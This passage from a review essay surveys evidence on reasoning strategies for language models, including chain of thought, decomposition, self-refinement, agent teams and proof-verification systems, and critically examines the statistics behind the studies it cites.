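The study also reports that adding agents stops being worthwhile once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, and calls this its most robust result. The corrected statistics support only the weaker claim that success rates tend to be higher where one agent already does well. The single agent's success rate is the predictor that remains significant after every correction, and its effect is positive. The term that represents shrinking gains from extra agents is no longer significant after correction for multiple tests.

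### Subject labels or task properties

Earlier work also suggested that reasoning methods suit some subjects better than others. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,218 comparisons between chain of thought and immediate answers from 110 papers. Chain of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, the average rose only from 56.1% to 56.8%. The paper's own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed a similar divide. The study doesn't match compute between the two methods, and it excludes decomposition and debate.

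On MMLU, the presence of an equals sign in the question or the model's reply explained the gain from written reasoning steps better than the question's subject did. Questions with an equals sign in either place accounted for up to 95% of the total gain. In a separate experiment, writing a plan accounted for little of the gain, while carrying out the calculations step by step accounted for much more. Running the plan as a program usually worked better than having the model do the calculations. Written steps therefore seem to help when a task requires many exact operations, whatever its subject.

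Hao and colleagues' results, in which extra steps lowered scores on mathematics, do not necessarily conflict with this, because the two studies used different baselines. Sprague and colleagues told models to answer immediately. Hao and colleagues' "direct" answers to GSM8K averaged 182 tokens, compared with 222 when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, so they already contained the working. The same problem affects comparisons between other papers. GPT-4o-mini's direct answers to GSM8K scored 32.8% in Liu and colleagues' study of decomposition and 92.7% in the *AFlow* paper. This difference alone can make a method seem excellent for mathematics in one study and useless in the other.

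Tasks with the same subject label can differ in how much they benefit from chain of thought. StrategyQA and CommonsenseQA are both labeled "commonsense", but Sprague and colleagues found consistent gains on StrategyQA, for 10 of 14 models, and little or none on CommonsenseQA. StrategyQA questions take several steps, while many CommonsenseQA questions need only one judgment.

Results also vary within a subject. *Reasoning Strategies in Large Language Models* (2025) compares four ways of prompting a model to solve logic puzzles, such as assuming that a statement is true and following the consequences. No strategy dominated across two sets of puzzles. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) sorts problems into types by keyword and has a judge score solutions written with different strategies. Verification tended to score best on problems that allow local checks, decomposition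 on procedural problems, and direct argument on proofs. Several strategies scored competitively within each type, so even these finer categories were only a weak guide to which strategy to use.

Headroom, the gap between the baseline score and a perfect one, is the easiest to measure of the properties that might replace subject labels. It limits gains but doesn't predict them well. On benchmarks where accuracy was already near its ceiling, such as GSM8K and MMLU, Lu and colleagues' system could mainly cut costs, by 66% to 89%. Self-Refine improved on direct answers by 1.1 points on GPQA, where 69 points were available, and by 5.5 on StrategyQA, where 31 were. In the agent study, baseline scores on web research, command-line tasks and financial analysis were all between 31% and 35%, but the best teams improved on them by a relative 9%, 2% and 81%, respectively.

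Stav and colleagues found that refinement tended to help more on tasks whose answers were easier to check, which gives some support to the idea that its value depends on verifiability. That idea doesn't explain the results for Pangu-7B. Reflection raised the model's scores by 6.1 points on arithmetic and 4.9 on both science questions and code, although a model can recheck a calculation more directly than a remembered fact. Those gains may come from the model's skill at revising, or just from the added instruction to think step by step.

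Divisibility fits the widest range of results. It accounts for the contrast between finance and planning tasks, the gains on Liu and colleagues' trivia story, and perhaps the loss from planning on ARC-Challenge, where many questions depend on a single fact. It's less clear why planning helped so much on HumanEval, whose short functions don't obviously divide into parts.

These properties explain the results better than subject labels do, but mostly after the fact. Kim and colleagues calculated a complexity score for each task, based partly on how much its steps depend on one another. Finance scored 0.41 and planning 0.42, so the score couldn't predict that teams would greatly improve results in finance and badly hurt them in planning. The researchers identified divisibility as the difference by reading records of what the agents had done.

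Their statistical model can't settle the question either. It uses the number of available tools as a property of the task, but the six benchmarks have 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 and 16 tools, so this number alone identifies the benchmark. The model correctly predicted the best type of team in 87% of held-out cases from those same benchmarks. When the researchers left out a whole benchmark, the model predicted success rates on it much less accurately.

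## Models that already reason on their own

Most of the models compared so far write a short solution unless a prompt or controller calls for a longer one. Newer models are often larger or trained to reason at length, so imposing a reasoning pattern on them might not help, and might even make their performance worse. Size and training to reason are separate changes, and the evidence on each comes from different experiments.

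### Five styles of thought at four sizes

Wen, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkPatterns-21k*, trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes to write thoughts in one of five styles before answering. To make the training data, they took 21,000 instructions with existing answers and had GPT-4o write a thought in each style to go between each instruction and its answer. A monologue is free-form, while a decomposition follows a fixed outline that lists the parts of the problem, analyses them and combines the results. In self-ask, a mentor questions a learner. In self-debate, two sides argue, and in self-critic, comments follow a draft.

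The table shows win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests. A language-model judge compares each reply with one from an older version of GPT-4.

| Style of thought | 3 billion parameters (%) | 7 billion (%) | 14 billion (%) | 32 billion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4 | 44.3 | 53.6 | 68.0 |
| Monologue | 32.5 | 31.2 | 66.2 | 71.6 |
| Decomposition | 21.9 | 46.7 | 58.4 | 50.8 |
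| Self-ask | 26.4 | 46.6 | 62.8 | 68.1 |
| Self-debate | 25.2 | 42.4 | 50.7 | 70.6 |
| Self-critic | 30.3 | 39.2 | 62.0 | 71.4 |

In the largest model, decomposition lowered the win rate by 17 points, and the standard error of each score is about two points. At 7 billion parameters the order was reversed, with decomposition doing best and monologue scoring 13 points below no thoughts at all. On a second test, AlpacaEval 2, decomposition also lowered the largest model's score, from 40.8% to 35.6% after correcting for reply length. But monologue raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on that test by 4.5 points. The table has one score per combination, so it can't show how much the results would change if the researchers retrained the models.

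Wen and colleagues conclude that models below 30 billion parameters benefit from most structured styles and that larger ones do better with free-form thought. Their table supports only part of this. At 32 billion parameters, self-critic trailed free-form monologue by just 0.2 points, or one request in 500, and only decomposition scored lower than using no thoughts. They also write that every style beat the baseline at every size, but six of the 20 Arena-Hard scores fall below it. The loss at 32 billion therefore looks specific to decomposition's rigid outline, which the model had to apply even to questions such as why many scientists don't believe in God.

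The training data may have put all the structured styles at a disadvantage. GPT-4o was instructed to write thoughts "naturally steering toward the given answer", so the conclusion of each debate was fixed before the first argument. A model trained on such text can learn to imitate checking without learning to find mistakes. The judge also rewarded the replies it preferred, and a preferred reply can still contain a wrong calculation.

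### A controller on top of a reasoning model

These Qwen2.5 models had no reinforcement learning on long solutions. Hao and colleagues tested RL-of-Thoughts on one model that does reason at length, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. It is "distilled", meaning that it learned by imitating solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. The controller had trained only with an ordinary Qwen model on MATH problems.

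The table compares RL-of-Thoughts with a vote over four chains of thought. The last column gives RL-of-Thoughts' lead over the same kind of vote on Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary model of the same size.

| Test | Vote, distilled model (%) | RL-of-Thoughts, distilled model (%) | Lead, distilled model | Lead, ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 56.7 | 63.3 | 6.7 | 16.7 |
| AMC 2023 | 67.5 | 77.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
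| MATH | 95.5 | 96.6 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| GSM8K | 96.1 | 98.9 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| GPQA | 60.9 | 67.2 | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| MMLU, science subjects | 89.0 | 90.8 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| StrategyQA | 82.8 | 86.2 | 3.4 | 0.6 |
| Average | 78.4 | 82.9 | 4.5 | 5.1 |

The controller's two largest leads with the distilled model come from the smallest tests, where it got two more answers right out of 30 on AIME and four more out of 40 on AMC, another mathematics contest. Without these tests, its average lead is 3.0 points with the distilled model and 1.9 with the ordinary one. With the distilled model, it also got 28 more of the 448 GPQA questions right. Training to reason evidently didn't make the controller redundant for this model.

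However, extra computation might explain the lead. The vote used four samples, while RL-of-Thoughts makes more calls per question, and a reasoning model can think at length in each call. A vote with the same number of tokens might score as well.

Other tests on reasoning models show smaller effects. Li, Yu and colleagues saw only small changes when they switched on Pangu-7B's own reasoning, and reviewing an answer raised or lowered the strongest models' scores by about a point.

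### How the patterns arise in training

A reasoning model may not need a prompt that asks for refinement, because it has already learned to revise during training. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, studied how this happens using Countdown, a game where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B with identical reinforcement learning. Their scores were similarly low at first, but after 250 training steps Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

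The difference seems to come from habits that Qwen had before this training. Gandhi and colleagues looked for verification, backtracking, subgoal setting (a form of decomposition) and backward chaining (working back from the target). Verification and backtracking together amount to refinement within one continuous text. Qwen did all four more often than Llama from the start. Reinforcement learning strengthens what appears in successful attempts, so it can't strengthen backtracking in a model that never backtracks.

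To test this explanation, the researchers briefly trained Llama on examples written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama matched Qwen when the examples contained the behaviours, but stayed at 30% to 35% when they were replaced with placeholder text of the same length, so longer output alone didn't help. Examples that showed the right behaviours but reached wrong answers worked as well as correct ones. In another experiment, Llama caught up after training on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text rich in these behaviours, but not after training on similar text with few of them.

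When the examples contained all four behaviours, reinforcement learning strengthened verification and backtracking, while subgoal setting and backward chaining faded. This suits Countdown, which has little to split into subproblems and where one calculation checks an attempt. Gandhi and colleagues expect other tasks to favour other behaviours, but they tested only this game. Subgoal setting survived when the starting examples paired it with backtracking alone, so the choice of examples also mattered.

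The results may differ from those in *ThinkPatterns-21k* because Llama, after imitating the habits, could try each one on real puzzles and keep those that led to right answers. Wen and colleagues' models did not go through this second stage.

Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, argue that training also produces something like debate. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro label solutions to 8,262 problems. DeepSeek-R1 asked and answered its own questions in a larger share of solutions than DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built on the same base. The gap was about 35 percentage points after adjusting for length. But one label, "conflict of perspectives", covers remarks such as "Wait, that can't be right", which another labeller could count as verification or backtracking, so the two studies may partly describe the same sentences under different names.

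The researchers also used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, to find a feature that responds to words such as "Oh!" in conversation. When they strengthened this feature in an 8-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, the model's accuracy on 1,024 Countdown puzzles rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. Pushing the feature in the opposite direction lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

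This is good evidence that the feature affects reasoning, but weaker evidence that debate helps. Randomly chosen conversational features beat random non-conversational ones by only about four points. The chosen feature also added nearly six checks per solution, which would help on Countdown whether or not the text resembled an argument between several people.

In a separate experiment, Kim, Lai and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-3B only for right answers and correct formatting. Its accuracy on Countdown rose from near zero to about 58%, and it began to question and contradict itself more often. The researchers also trained models on written dialogues or monologues before the reinforcement learning. At step 40, Qwen scored 38% if it had first been trained on dialogues and 28% if it had been trained on monologues. Qwen without either eventually caught up with the dialogue version, so the dialogues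 sped up learning without clearly raising final accuracy.

Llama showed a larger gap at step 150, with 40% after dialogues and about 18% after monologues. The monologues may have held it back, since the same model reached about 30% after 250 steps with no examples in Gandhi and colleagues' experiment.

### When a reasoning model fails to split a task

A model that has learned to reason at length can still organise its work badly. In *DialogueReason*, Shu, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave the reasoning model QwQ-32B several unrelated questions in one prompt. On the 2024 AIME, its accuracy fell from 74.4% with one question per prompt to 26.7% with ten. The reasoning for ten questions was only 3% longer than for one, so each question got about a tenth of the usual reasoning. On the easier MATH-500, accuracy fell from 97.6% to 89.6%.

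In some replies, the model worked through the first question and ignored the rest, while in others it kept switching between questions without finishing any. Shu and colleagues retrained it to reason as a dialogue between several characters and report better results on the harder combinations.

A simpler fix is to have code send each question separately, which would restore the single-question accuracy. This is decomposition with a perfect split and no answers to combine. Few real tasks are lists of unrelated questions, but the experiment shows that a reasoning model can fail to split a task even when the split is obvious.

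### Systems that write, check and revise proofs

Developers of the most capable systems still build reasoning patterns into the harness around a reasoning model. In mathematics, they usually use refinement with a separate checking step. Aletheia, a research agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think, has a generator that writes a proof, a verifier that looks for errors and a reviser that repairs them. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) adds that Aletheia can search the literature and check expressions with tools, so some of its feedback comes from outside the model.

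*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Aletheia solved 6 of 10 problems in FirstProof, a set of research questions that mathematicians had answered but not yet made public. This score doesn't show how much the loop added. The paper also describes a verify-and-refine procedure that solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, using models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. The same models did much worse without it. But each of the six problems is worth 17 percentage points, and repeated checks use far more computation than a single attempt.

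As in other forms of refinement, a false alarm can spoil a correct proof. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a checking agent that failed in three runs to confirm a valid proof by Aletheia. The proof relied on an assumption that specialists leave unstated. Even after the researchers supplied this assumption and a sketch of the solution, the agent still raised a false alarm, which it then withdrew. OSVerify, a system described in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), is designed to limit such mistakes by having one agent flag possible errors and another check whether they are real.

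The opposite risk is that a verifier approves a wrong proof. In *At the Limits of Computability* (2026), one model writes a proof, scores it for correctness and format, and revises it until both scores are perfect, so an error that the model can't recognise will pass. The system reduces this risk by first testing each conjecture without relying on the model's judgment. The conjectures describe how a simple computing machine behaves, and only those that correctly predict every step in a trial reach the proof stage.

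A stricter voting rule trades one kind of error for the other. The graders in *TCS-BENCH* (2026), a test of research-level proofs in theoretical computer science, make four calls to a cheap model and accept a proof only if at least three approve it. Suppose each call is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. A wrong proof then passes with probability

$$4(0.1)^3(0.9) + (0.1)^4 \approx 0.4\%,$$

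but the rule also rejects about 5% of correct proofs. As with other votes, shared mistakes would weaken this protection.

On this benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 30.3% and Gemini 3.1 DeepThink scored 52%. The difference could come from extra computation, repeated checking or changes to the model itself. An entry named Colosseum Cross Model had the highest score, 71%, three points above GPT 5.6 Pro at its maximum setting. The scores are for whole systems, so they don't show how much a loop adds to any one model.

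Some systems also split the proof. *ReasFlow* (2026) proves one lemma (an intermediate result) at a time and sends each proof to a verifier, which lists the problems if it rejects the proof. In case studies, the verifier caught hidden assumptions and circular arguments, but according to the paper, human review is still necessary because all the reasoning is in ordinary language.

*Turing Agent* (2026) translates proofs into a formal language so that a program can check them. It is built on a DeepSeek model and breaks each proof into parts, which it verifies in parallel. It completed formal proofs for three theoretical computer science problems from a collection that OpenAI published in October 2026.

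Formal checking makes decomposition much safer. The checker verifies both the parts and how they fit together, so a bad split can waste time but can't produce a false theorem. The formal statement may still not match the original question, which *Turing Agent* addresses with a separate review of meaning.

### Teams of agents

The largest systems divide research among many agents. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* compares Rethlas, in which one generator and one verifier take turns, with Danus, in which a group of agents builds a shared network of verified facts. Each fact can rest only on earlier ones, which rules out circular arguments. Agents can reuse one another's results without reading every failed attempt, so they do less of the repeated reading that makes multi-agent debate use so much compute.

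OpenAI used a much larger team of agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that found the proof had around 10,000 agents running at once and reached the result about 88 hours after the effort began. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours turning the proof into a form that the proof checker Lean could verify.

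The work combined several patterns. OpenAI asked some groups to prove that the fluid's motion stays smooth and others to show that it can break down. This resembles a debate with assigned sides, but neither side had to persuade a judge, because a valid proof would settle the matter. OpenAI also encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used its Codex tool to collect the most useful ideas and share them between groups.

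People also redirected the work while it was under way. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. It also switched to a further-trained version of the model when one became available.

The 10,000 agents working on Navier–Stokes wrote about 130 billion tokens and sent 2.7 million messages, or roughly 13 million tokens and 270 messages each. OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

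It is hard to tell how much of this organisation was necessary. OpenAI's account doesn't include a run with a single agent or one with 10,000 agents that couldn't communicate. The second would be closer to a plain vote, and a fairer comparison, because a proof checker can pick out one correct proof among thousands of failures. The improved model, the Euler solution and the exchange of ideas all changed during the same few days, so their effects can't be separated. The controlled comparison of agent teams by Kim, Gu and colleagues didn't include mathematical research.

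An earlier result suggests that a specialised proof system isn't always needed. An OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős, and outside mathematicians checked the proof. eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that this was a general-purpose reasoning model, not one built to search through proof strategies. The model may still have made many attempts.
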